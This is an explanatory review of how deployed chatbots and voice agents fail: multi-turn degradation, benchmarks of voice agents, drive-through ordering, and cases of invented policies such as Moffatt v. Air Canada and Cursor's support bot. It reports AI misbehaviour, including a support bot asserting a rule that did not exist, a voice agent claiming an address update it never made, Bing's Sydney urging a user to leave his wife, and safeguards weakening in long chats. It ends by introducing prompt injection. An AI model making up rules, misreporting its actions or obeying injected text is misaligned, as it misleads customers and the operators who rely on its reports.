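Models can also go wrong in short conversations. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with just two. They found no loss when a user sent a German document for translation two sentences at a time. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation valid, whereas a later piece of a split instruction can change the whole answer. A customer who explains one complicated request over three messages may therefore have more trouble than one who asks ten unrelated questions in one chat.

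Lowering the temperature improved reliability much less in conversations than with single messages. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, unreliability stayed around 30 even with both the model and the simulated user at 0. A single different token in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation.

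### Four causes

Laban and colleagues propose a chain of four causes: models write long replies, answer too soon, make wrong assumptions to do so, and then rely on their earlier attempts. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

Models generally scored lower in conversations where their replies were longer. The researchers sorted each model's ten conversations on a task by average reply length, and scores averaged 40.7 in the shortest fifth and 35.6 in the longest. They attribute this to long replies containing more guesses, which the model later confuses with things the user said. On tool calls, however, the shortest replies did worst. The five-point difference is also small beside the total loss of 26, so length can't be the main cause.

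Premature answers are much more strongly associated with failure. In code and maths, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other tasks the models nearly always answered at once, so this comparison wasn't possible. A wrong early answer doesn't lower the score by itself, because the test counts the best attempt in each conversation, as Laban and colleagues point out in the 2026 version. Either the early answer spoils the later ones, or models tend to answer early on problems that they would have got wrong anyway. These figures can't show which.

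A model that answers early has to assume whatever the user hasn't said yet, for instance that snowballs don't melt. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that a provisional answer suited to a typical user is a reasonable strategy, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. They think the trouble comes afterwards, when the simulated user supplies the next fact without ever objecting to a wrong guess, and the model takes this as a sign that the guess was right.

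The fourth cause is reliance on earlier attempts. The first sign of this was that each new answer tended to be longer than the last, as if the model were patching the old answer instead of replacing it. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* later tested this cause directly by taking finished conversations, replacing every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", and having the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, although receiving instructions in pieces had lowered the five models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224. The small average gain combines large gains and large losses. On right-or-wrong tasks, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded, and 15% of the successful ones now failed. Scores rose by 0.22 on tool calls but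 fell by 0.13 on code, where an earlier draft is presumably useful.

Some of those conversations would have improved on any second attempt. To check for this, the researchers reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, both with the model's earlier replies blanked and with them left in. Scores were 0.36 higher with the replies blanked, so the replies themselves were lowering the scores. But most of these conversations had gone badly, which left more room for improvement.

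Models also carry over problems from their earlier replies in conversations with real users. Huang and colleagues had a model check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 gave in 150 real conversations. The checking model flagged 14.3% of the replies, spread over 39.3% of the conversations, as carrying over something wrong or unwanted from an earlier reply. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked to switch to another, and the new code kept a setting that suited only the first. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 96 faulty replies of the three most common kinds. The checking model no longer found the fault in any of them. Regenerating the replies would have removed a few of the faults anyway, but very unlikely all 96, so the content of the earlier replies matters more than their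 length.

Early neural chatbots often ignored the conversation history. Current models use it, but they give too much weight to some parts, including their own mistakes, and too little to others. In the summarising task, where the user sent new documents in each message, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third.

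### Restating the information

If the problem is that facts lie scattered through the conversation, repeating them might help. Laban and colleagues tried this on the four right-or-wrong tasks, in two ways:

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them repeated in a last message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
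| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating all the earlier information in a final message recovered about half of the loss, but this is hard to do in practice because an assistant doesn't know which message will be the customer's last. Repeating everything at each turn is practical, but it recovered only 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. With both methods, the model received every fact in one message and still did far worse than with the same list in a fresh conversation. The remaining difference is that the conversation still contained the model's old replies. This is why Laban and colleagues advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said so far and take it to a new chat.

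### Would real users do better or worse?

All of these scores come from conversations with a simulated user, and Laban and colleagues argue that models probably do worse in real ones. Their simulated user never changes its mind, misunderstands a term or gives up in frustration, and by the end it has always supplied everything the model needs. They cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people had to pass on an instruction through a chat and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

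There are also reasons to expect real conversations to go better. A person who reads "three hours" can reply "no, some of them melt", which makes it clear that the model's answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues also found that many real follow-up messages make sense on their own, so the model doesn't need the earlier messages to understand them. The argument is convincing for complicated requests that customers actually split across messages. For customer service as a whole, the size of the loss is unknown, because none of these studies compared real users who explained everything at once with real users who didn't.

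### Newer models

Newer models still lose accuracy in long conversations, though somewhat less than before. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a short news report in The Decoder, describes a retest by Laban's team on the same six tasks. The loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python.

Liu and colleagues found a bigger drop on the four right-or-wrong tasks. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5 when it received the instructions in pieces, compared with about 91 when it received them all at once (they report 92.7, but their four task scores average 91). That is a relative loss of 47%, compared with 38% for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. They had put the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing sequence can't explain the drop.

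The most recent results, from *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* in September 2026, are better. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B lost 22. Grok had the highest scores with complete instructions but lost more than Luna, so an operator can't use single-message scores to pick the steadiest model for conversation.

### Remedies from 2026

Liu and colleagues put a second model call, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. One rule was to keep the facts from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6 and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9. Summarising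 the conversation brought GPT-4o-mini only to 54.7, and a system that stored and retrieved facts about the user brought it only to 56.5, so forgetting is not the main problem.

Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, keep the conversation as it is and mark which of the user's messages matter. Each piece *t* gets a relevance score

$$\text{rel}(t) = 0.6\,\text{sem}(t) + 0.2\,\text{lex}(t) + 0.2\,\text{pos}(t)$$

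where sem is its similarity in meaning to a stated goal, such as giving a final number, lex is the share of words it has in common with that goal, and pos is highest in the middle of the conversation, to make up for models' neglect of middle turns. SeDT labels pieces with at least average relevance "confirmed" and the rest "uncertain". Beside each piece it also writes a running total, the sum of the scores from that piece to the end. The model sees all this when it writes its final answer.

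SeDT improved scores in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by 5.6 to 37.7 points, and reduced unreliability in seven. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 53.3 to 68.7, compared with 86.0 when it was given complete instructions. Setti and colleagues compare the 68.7 favourably with the 66.5 that GPT-4o-mini reached with a final recapitulation. But the 66.5 average includes database queries, which they left out and which were GPT-4o-mini's weakest of the four tasks in conversation. SeDT may therefore be no better than plain repetition.

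It is also doubtful that the scores identify which pieces matter. In the paper's own example, a user asks what percentage of a dance class does hip-hop. The highest-scoring piece gets 0.28, including 0.20 for being in the middle. The last piece, which explains that everyone not in the other two groups does hip-hop, gets 0.12 and the label "uncertain", although the problem can't be solved without it. When Setti and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, GPT-4o-mini got 60.8 instead of 68.0, but they tried this on only 25 problems.

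Training has worked best so far, at least on small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to ask for missing details and wait to answer until they had them all. They then gave one copy of each model all the details in a single message and another copy the same details spread over a conversation, and trained the second copy to bring its token probabilities closer to the first's. On maths problems spread over a conversation, five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights then reached 92–100% of their original single-message scores.

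Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.7 in conversation before training, 55.6 after learning to wait, and 71.7 after the second stage, level with its single-message score of 71.5. Waiting therefore recovered about two-fifths of the loss. This is better evidence about premature answers than the original correlation, because the researchers changed the behaviour and measured the result. Chen and colleagues also tried four methods without training, including a rule in the system prompt, but these raised scores only marginally or lowered them. They tested mostly with a cooperative simulated user, and the smallest model's single-message score fell by 7.6 points after training.

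### Bing's "Sydney" and ChatGPT's safeguards

In these experiments the model gives a wrong answer to a well-defined task. Two companies have reported that long conversations can also worsen a model's manner and weaken its safety training.

Microsoft opened a test version of a chat assistant in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it argued with them, insulted them or called itself Sydney, its internal code name. In the best-known conversation, about two hours long, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft wrote on its blog on 15 February that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question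 it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, after which the user had to start a new one, and to 50 turns a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 a few days later and went on relaxing them. The company said most people found what they wanted within five turns, so the limit made little difference to them. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier replies from the context, much as Laban and colleagues advise. But a five-turn limit would do little for a customer who splits a request across several messages, since the loss in performance begins with the second message. Roose had also deliberately pushed the assistant by asking about its hidden desires, so the case doesn't show what effect length alone would have had.

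In a blog post on 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. It gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company said it was working to make the safeguards reliable in long conversations and across several conversations with the same person. It published no figures on how often they failed or after how many messages. On the day of the post, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

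## Accents, noise and interruptions in spoken dialogue

When a customer phones a company or orders from a car, the system receives sound instead of text. An unfamiliar accent, a noisy café or an "mm-hmm" at the wrong moment can cause failures that have no equivalent in typed chat. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured such failures with simulated callers. Restaurant chains have used voice systems for millions of real orders but have published much less about how well the systems work.

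### One misheard letter

Most voice agents follow one of two designs. A cascade is a chain of three parts: a speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, and writes text only where it needs to, for example in a tool call. It can usually reply sooner, and it has access to things that a transcript leaves out, such as tone. (There are also hybrids, in which a model takes in audio but writes text for a synthesiser to read.)

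Suppose a caller wants to change a flight, and the booking code is F7KQ2M. In a cascade, the call might go wrong like this:

1. The caller reads out the code. "F" and "S" differ mainly in high frequencies, which an ordinary phone line cuts off.
2. The recogniser gives "S" a probability of 52% and "F" 48%, so it writes "S7KQ2M".
3. The language model copies this into a tool call that looks up the booking.
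4. The tool finds no such booking under the caller's surname, so the identity check fails.
5. The agent asks for the code again. The voice, the line and the recogniser are the same as before, so the mistake is likely to be the same too.
6. After a few attempts, the agent gives up or hands the call to a human, although it could have changed the flight itself.

The language model can't recover the "F" because it receives only the recogniser's text, which is now the same whether the caller said "F" or "S". The text also omits the recogniser's near tie between the two letters, unless the designers include its second choice. Mishearing "cancel my order" as "cancel my border" would do little harm because the context makes the right word clear, but a misheard code still looks valid.

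Small error rates per character add up over a spoken code. If a recogniser gets each character right 97% of the time, independently, it gets a whole six-character code right only 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of the time. At 90% per character, the figure is 53%. One wrong character would barely change the usual measure of a recogniser, which is the share of words it gets wrong over a whole call.

### EVA-Bench

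In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested 12 voice agents for ServiceNow: seven cascades, three speech-to-speech models and two hybrids. The 213 scenarios cover airline customer service, human resources in healthcare and IT support, and many depend on names, confirmation codes or licence numbers. Each scenario had been completed in text by at least one leading model, so none was impossible.

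The simulated caller is itself a cascade, built around GPT-5.1. It has a goal and fixed rules for making choices, such as accepting an earlier flight only if it costs less than $200 extra. Automatic checks flag calls in which the caller strayed from its instructions, and the software reruns them. On the four systems with a reported figure, this happened in 12% of trials.

Each call gets two verdicts, and it must meet a threshold on all three measures to pass either one:

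- **Accuracy:** the company's database ends in exactly the right state, the agent keeps to the policies and facts, and it pronounces important details correctly.
- **Experience:** the agent speaks at the right time, moves the conversation forward, and keeps its replies short enough to follow by ear.

No agent passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, came closest, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. A cascade built around GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy, 50%, but passed only 0.7% of calls on experience, mostly because of poor timing. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to respond on turns with a tool call. Deployed cascades may be faster, because the tested ones did not use several common techniques for reducing delay.

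Bogavelli and colleagues repeated 90 scenarios with a French-accented caller, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. The accent lowered the cascades' task completion rate by 10 percentage points on average and 17 in the worst case. Noise also lowered it by 10 points, and the combination lowered it by 19, roughly the sum of the separate effects. None of the three speech-to-speech models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy, and their average with accent and noise combined stayed within five points of the clean result. On clean audio, the best speech-to-speech model and the best cascade performed about equally, each completing about 74% of tasks.

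Transcription probably explains much of the difference. Across the seven cascades, task completion had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of names, codes and other key details that the recogniser got right. The language model matters too. Of two cascades with the same recogniser, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%, though their synthesisers also differed. The least affected cascade got significantly worse on 11% of the comparisons and the most affected on 87%, so an operator can't judge a system's robustness by its design alone.

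Turn-taking, meaning when the agent speaks and when it stays quiet, was the most often affected, worsening significantly in 81% of the comparisons. Speech-to-speech models also got worse. Many systems treat the caller's turn as finished after a short silence. Chatter in a café can mask that silence and delay the reply, while a caller who pauses to find a booking code can trigger a reply too early.

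The accent results need some caution because the test used one French accent, and the accented caller had a different voice from the ordinary caller. Part of the effect may come from the voice. The simulated caller also rarely interrupted, unlike real callers.

### The same tasks in text and in speech

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) included interruptions. It tested speech-to-speech agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 retail, airline and telecoms tasks from the successor to the text-only *τ-bench*. These agents are full-duplex, which means they can listen while they speak. The test software divides each call into 200-millisecond slices, and in each slice the two sides exchange exactly 200 milliseconds of audio. The software can pause the call between slices to give GPT-4.1, which plays the caller, time to decide whether to interrupt.

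In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with American-accented callers on a quiet line, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, noise, gaps in the audio and interruptions.

The text and speech tests use the same tasks but different models. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or so. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, completed 54% of the tasks in text, only three points more than the best voice agent on a quiet line. So the gap of at least 34 points between GPT-5 and the voice agents may be due as much to the lack of reasoning as to speech. The drop from quiet to realistic calls, which ranged from 5 to 14 points, is better evidence of how sound affects performance because it compares each agent with itself.

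On the 114 retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time:

| Retail calls | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet line, American accents | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Varied accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Everything added | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and that of Google's by only one. With 114 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two of these scores is roughly six points if the runs are independent. The drop for xAI's agent is therefore probably real, but the agent's four-point gain from interruptions could easily be chance.

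This complicates the finding that accents don't harm speech-to-speech models. GPT-Realtime-1.5's score fell 11 points with accented callers in *τ-Voice*, but its accuracy didn't fall significantly in *EVA-Bench*. Chance or the wider range of accents could explain the difference. Bogavelli and colleagues also object that *τ-Voice* changes the caller's personality along with the accent. Still, xAI's agent shows that processing audio directly doesn't guarantee that a system will handle accents well. As with written dialects, the same customers would be affected every time.

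The agents also had different faults in turn-taking. The table covers realistic calls in all three domains. "Reaction time" is the average of the delay before the agent replies and the delay before it stops talking when the caller interrupts.

| Agent | Reaction time | Responded when it should | Turns in which it interrupted the caller | Ignored sounds it should ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
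| OpenAI | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI's agent responded every time a caller spoke to it, but it also reacted to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark to someone else in the room. Google's agent was better at ignoring these, but it failed to respond to many things callers said to it. In one call, a customer said "Give me a moment" to another person, and Google's agent stopped mid-sentence to answer, "Sure, take your time."

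Two reviewers then examined 91 failed calls. The agents might have been expected to complete these tasks, because text models, or most of the voice agents on a quiet line, had done so. Identity checks were the main obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. These agents have no separate recogniser, but they still have to write the name or code as text to look it up, so they can make the same mistake as a cascade. Among the calls that failed on a quiet line, the reviewers attributed 13 failures to the agent's logic and 10 to transcription. One agent told a customer that it had updated the shipping address when it had made no tool call.

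Both studies used synthetic voices and only English. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) extended this kind of test to other languages. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer benchmark with six settings, still uses no recordings of real people. The voice agents in *τ-Voice* date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Drive-through ordering

Drive-throughs are noisy, but their menus are short and customers don't have to verify their identity. McDonald's began testing IBM's voice-ordering system in 2021 and installed it in more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July, citing "a thoughtful review" in a memo quoted by The Washington Times (2024). According to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*, McDonald's said the trial had made it confident that voice ordering had a future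 in its restaurants, but declined to comment on the system's accuracy. IBM called the technology fast and accurate in demanding conditions.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Customers posted videos in which the system kept adding chicken nuggets to an order, put ketchup and butter with ice cream, or picked up an order from another car, but the videos can't show how common these errors were. Unnamed sources told CNBC that the system had trouble with accents and dialects. This fits the benchmark results for cascades, but neither company confirmed it.

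Taco Bell had similar publicity in 2025. eWeek's *Taco Bell Scales Back AI Plans as Drive-Through Tech Faces Problems* describes a clip in which a customer seems to crash the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water. In another, the system keeps asking a man what he wants to drink after he has ordered a soda. A quantity limit in ordinary code would stop the first, which was probably a prank. In the second, the system seems to have lost track of the order, so neither looks like a problem with hearing. Dane Mathews, the chain's chief digital and technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the system sometimes let him down and that the company was still learning, and suggested that human staff might do better at busy restaurants.

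Taco Bell's retreat from voice ordering was brief. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had it at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states. In October the company said that workers at these restaurants were quitting less, according to *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (PYMNTS, 2026). Lower turnover may matter to the company, but it doesn't measure how many orders were right.

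McDonald's is also trying again, with a system called Archy that takes orders in English and Spanish. At an investor meeting in September 2026, the company said Archy was 90% accurate (Durbin, 2026, *More tech and hand-breaded chicken coming to McDonald's*). *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the company's figures as unaudited and says the US rollout will start in 2027. In June, an X account called McFranchisee had claimed that Archy completed about 90% of more than a million transactions without human help. McDonald's had not confirmed this, according to The Washington Times (2026).

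The two 90% figures may measure different things. An order can go through without human help and still be wrong. "Accuracy" could also refer to items or to whole orders. If Archy gets each item right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a four-item order completely right about 66% of the time.

In PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), the burger chain Checkers & Rally's reports that its system takes 1.1 million orders a month and that the number needing help from staff has halved since January. That suggests real improvement, but the halving doesn't show how many orders still need help. The share could have fallen from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%.

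Chick-fil-A has decided to keep human order-takers, though its chief executive gives hospitality as the reason, not accuracy. *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026) also describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor, phoned a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese. The AI assistant kept responding that he wanted two pizzas, despite his repeated corrections. He had no easy way to reach a person, so he went to the restaurant, where staff told him that the system had a bug.

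## Invented policies, insults and false promises by company chatbots

A chatbot can receive a customer's message correctly and still reply with a false refund rule or offer to sell a car for a dollar. The model usually produces a false rule because it lacks the right information and generates something plausible instead. It makes the one-dollar offer because a user's text has overridden the operator's instructions. Better documents help prevent false rules but do little to stop users from overriding instructions.

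### Answering from company documents

A model's weights hold a great deal about refunds in general but nothing dependable about one shop's refund policy. Many companies therefore have the system look up the relevant documents first, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An answer is grounded if those documents support it. Suppose a customer asks "Can I return a sale item?" and the shop allows only exchanges. The system should work like this:

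1. The search finds the passage on sale items.
2. The software puts the passage in the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from the supplied text or admit that the answer isn't there.
3. The model replies that the customer can exchange the item but can't get a refund.

If the search returns last year's policy, the model may accurately summarise the wrong document. If it returns nothing useful, perhaps because nobody wrote a rule for sale items, the model should decline to answer. Even when instructed to decline, it may state a 30-day return rule, because so many shops have one that the wording is highly probable. The reply can also depart from a correctly retrieved passage, for example by offering "a refund or exchange" because the two words often occur together. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

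*SoK* (2026), a review of these systems, adds less obvious causes. A passage may be on the right topic but lack the fact the customer needs, two documents may contradict each other, or the model may overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. In a system that searches several times before it answers, a detail invented in one round can also affect the next search. The review cites legal research tools with hallucination rates of up to 33%, despite their vendors' claims.

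### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's reply, quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), invited customers who had already travelled to apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow applications after travel.

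Moffatt booked the outward flight that day and a return flight five days later. An Air Canada employee had estimated by phone that each would cost about $380 (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) at the bereavement rate, but there was no evidence that they discussed when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November and spent the winter trying to get the money. In February 2023 another employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the policy page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

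The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the policy page, and it relied on contract terms that it never gave the tribunal.

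On 14 February 2024 tribunal member Christopher Rivers ruled for Moffatt, holding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. The airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another, or why the policy page deserved more trust than the chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, reports that the airline asserted that the chatbot was a separate entity. In the decision, that claim is Rivers's summary of the effect of the airline's argument, which he calls "a remarkable submission".

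The award came to $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (It should have been about $10 higher. Rivers gives the price of the two flights as $1,630.36, but the fares he lists add up to $1,640.36.)

The Air Canada decision doesn't establish that a language model invented a policy, although articles about AI often use the case as an example of that. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the exchange took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the reply in advance. If so, the airline's mistake was to keep two versions of one rule, and a modern system would also give the wrong answer if it retrieved the wrong version.

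### MyCity and Cursor

New York City opened a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. According to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*, the chatbot was meant to draw directly on the city government's websites. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that its advice would lead businesses to break the law. It said, for example, that landlords did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's own website, discrimination over a "lawful source of income", including such assistance, has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The chatbot also said that employers could take a share of staff tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

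The correct rule on housing was therefore available, and either the search missed it or the reply contradicted it. Determining which would require the passages that the chatbot retrieved. The difference in wording may have contributed, because a search that relies on shared words would be unlikely to match "rental assistance" with "lawful source of income".

The city kept the chatbot online, as Offenhartz reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024). Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and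 proposed to scrap it to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the company Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. One user wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" that, according to eWeek, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Anysphere had no such rule. Sam was an AI system that probably had no relevant document to draw on. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts, according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions, but nobody has counted them.

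A company's support documents can't cover a bug that its engineers haven't found yet. The chatbot should have replied that the cause was unknown and handed the case to a person who could investigate. The invented rule was easy to believe because many software subscriptions limit the number of devices.

### How often answers depart from their sources

Many tests of document-based answering give the model the right document and measure only how often its reply departs from the text. In FACTS Grounding, one of four tests in a Google suite, the document can be up to 32,000 tokens. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74.2% of the time, GPT-5 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and o4-mini 29.3%.

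According to *Thomson* (2026), each judge passes or fails a reply as a whole, and a reply that doesn't address the request fails even if nothing in it is invented. So these scores don't mean that a quarter of what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote was invented. For example, if 98.5% of a model's statements are supported and errors are independent, a reply of 20 statements is fully supported only 74% of the time.

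Other tests give very different figures. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that human readers found at least one unsupported or contradictory passage in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. For models up to mid-2025, *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Rankings also change between tests, so an operator's choice of model could depend on which leaderboard they use. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 on FACTS Grounding by 69.0% to 50.0%. But on the shopping and gaming questions of *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), GPT-5.1 passed 70.8% of the grounding checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0%, the best and worst results of any model.

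Some of the spread comes from the judges, which are usually language models themselves. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a Qwen model labelled 65.2% of 916 answers hallucinatory, while a Gemma model labelled 97.7% of the same set hallucinatory. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge. Comparisons that use the same judge are more useful. In the same study, all three judges found fewer hallucinations after a repair step that only deleted unsupported claims than after one that could also rewrite them. However, deletion sometimes removed correct information along with the error.

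### When the documents don't have the answer

A customer may ask about something that no document covers. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested this with three commercial systems, including their search software. They collected 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and asked every question three times. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. A system should decline to answer those questions, so the researchers counted any answer as a violation. They counted even true answers, because these must have come from the model's training.

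| System | Right when it answered | Declined, all questions | Answered without a source (of 54 attempts) | False answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 | 6 |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 | 20 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 | 3 |

Retrieval made a large difference. GPT-5.4, the model behind OpenAI's system, was right only 34% of the time when it answered without documents. The three systems were about equally accurate when they answered, but Google's almost never declined to answer, even though it was prompted to do so if the documents lacked the answer.

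How readily a system should decline depends on the cost of being wrong. Do Rosario and colleagues award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*k* for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than declining only if

$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With *k* = 1, a system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It should be at least 80% sure with *k* = 4 and at least 90% sure with *k* = 9. OpenAI's system had the best score for every *k* tested, while Google's fell from second at *k* = 1 to third at *k* = 9. A shop might reasonably set *k* low for questions about gift wrapping and high for questions about refunds.

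CustomGPT.ai's system also failed users by declining to answer 289 times, or about one time in ten, when the documents did contain the answer, usually because its search had returned nothing. Links to sources were poor protection against errors, since 98% of its wrong answers to questions the documents covered cited at least one source.

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, although their product did not come first. Eighteen questions are too few to separate it from OpenAI's, but the gap between those two systems and Google's is too large to be chance. Google's system ran on a Flash model with minimal reasoning, so Google's larger models might behave differently. Of the Google system's 53 unsupported answers, 33 were true because the questions were about public facts. A model's training data contains nothing correct about a private company's unpublished rules, so the share of false answers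 would presumably be higher for questions about those rules, but the study did not test this.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also found that a model can be good at reading documents but bad at declining to answer. With 128,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for grounding but invented an answer to 30.4% of questions about things that did not exist. Most models invented more answers as the prompt grew longer, so an operator who adds every document to be safe may make the problem worse.

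### Text that acts as an instruction

The operator's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give priority to the operator's part. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the network's design prevents a sentence in a customer's message from acting as an instruction.

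Prompt injection uses text in one part of the prompt to override instructions in another. The text can come from the user or from a web page, email or document that the system retrieves. In the latter case, the user may be the victim and never see the text.

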